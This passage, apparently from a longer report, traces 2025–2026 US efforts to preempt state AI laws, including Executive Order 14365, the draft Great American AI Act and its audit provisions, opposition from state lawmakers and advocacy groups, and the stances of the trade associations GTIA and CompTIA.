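By 17 November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering another attempt to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and President Trump publicly backed the idea the next day, according to the Center for American Progress. That attempt failed too. In December Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a law firm's update, describes it as still uncertain whether the administration will get its way. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the order in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025),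 but said it was essential for Congress to act.

On 20 March 2026 the White House released a national policy framework with recommendations for legislation (K&L Gates, *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, 2026). On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audit requirement brings the draft closer to a national standard than the 2025 moratorium was. The draft would probably have displaced the duties that Colorado's Act,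 as signed, placed on companies that build AI, and left more of the Denver bank's duties in place.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. More than 200 state lawmakers opposed it, some fearing that companies would use its broad wording in court against state laws it was not meant to reach, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. In a letter described in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026), over 130 organisations asked instead for "a strong federal floor" that states could build on. Hyman had ruled out such a floor for data breaches. The dispute was still open on 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy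 Information Center had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December.

Neither CompTIA, Inc. nor GTIA is known to have taken a position on any of these proposals. CCIA and CTA signed a January 2026 coalition letter supporting a limited period of preemption, published by Americans for Prosperity (2026), but CompTIA and GTIA did not.

GTIA has begun to talk about regulation. Channel Dive reported from its annual conference in August 2026 that its chief executive, Dan Wensley, said rules were coming and the industry would either write them or have them imposed. GTIA is also the trade association partner in a consortium, launched by a Texas A&M University institute, that wants the IT services industry to write its own rules before government does. RCPmag's *GTIA Launches Tremendous AI Initiative for MSP Education & Support at ChannelCon* (2026) described the consortium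 and a separate GTIA programme to write standards for firms that manage AI for their customers. The column wrongly called CompTIA a "parent company" of GTIA; CompTIA, Inc. supplies training courses to GTIA's members.

Wensley's remark fits the old association's preference for letting companies choose how to meet a standard. It is not an argument for preemption, because an industry code could operate alongside state laws as easily as under a federal law.
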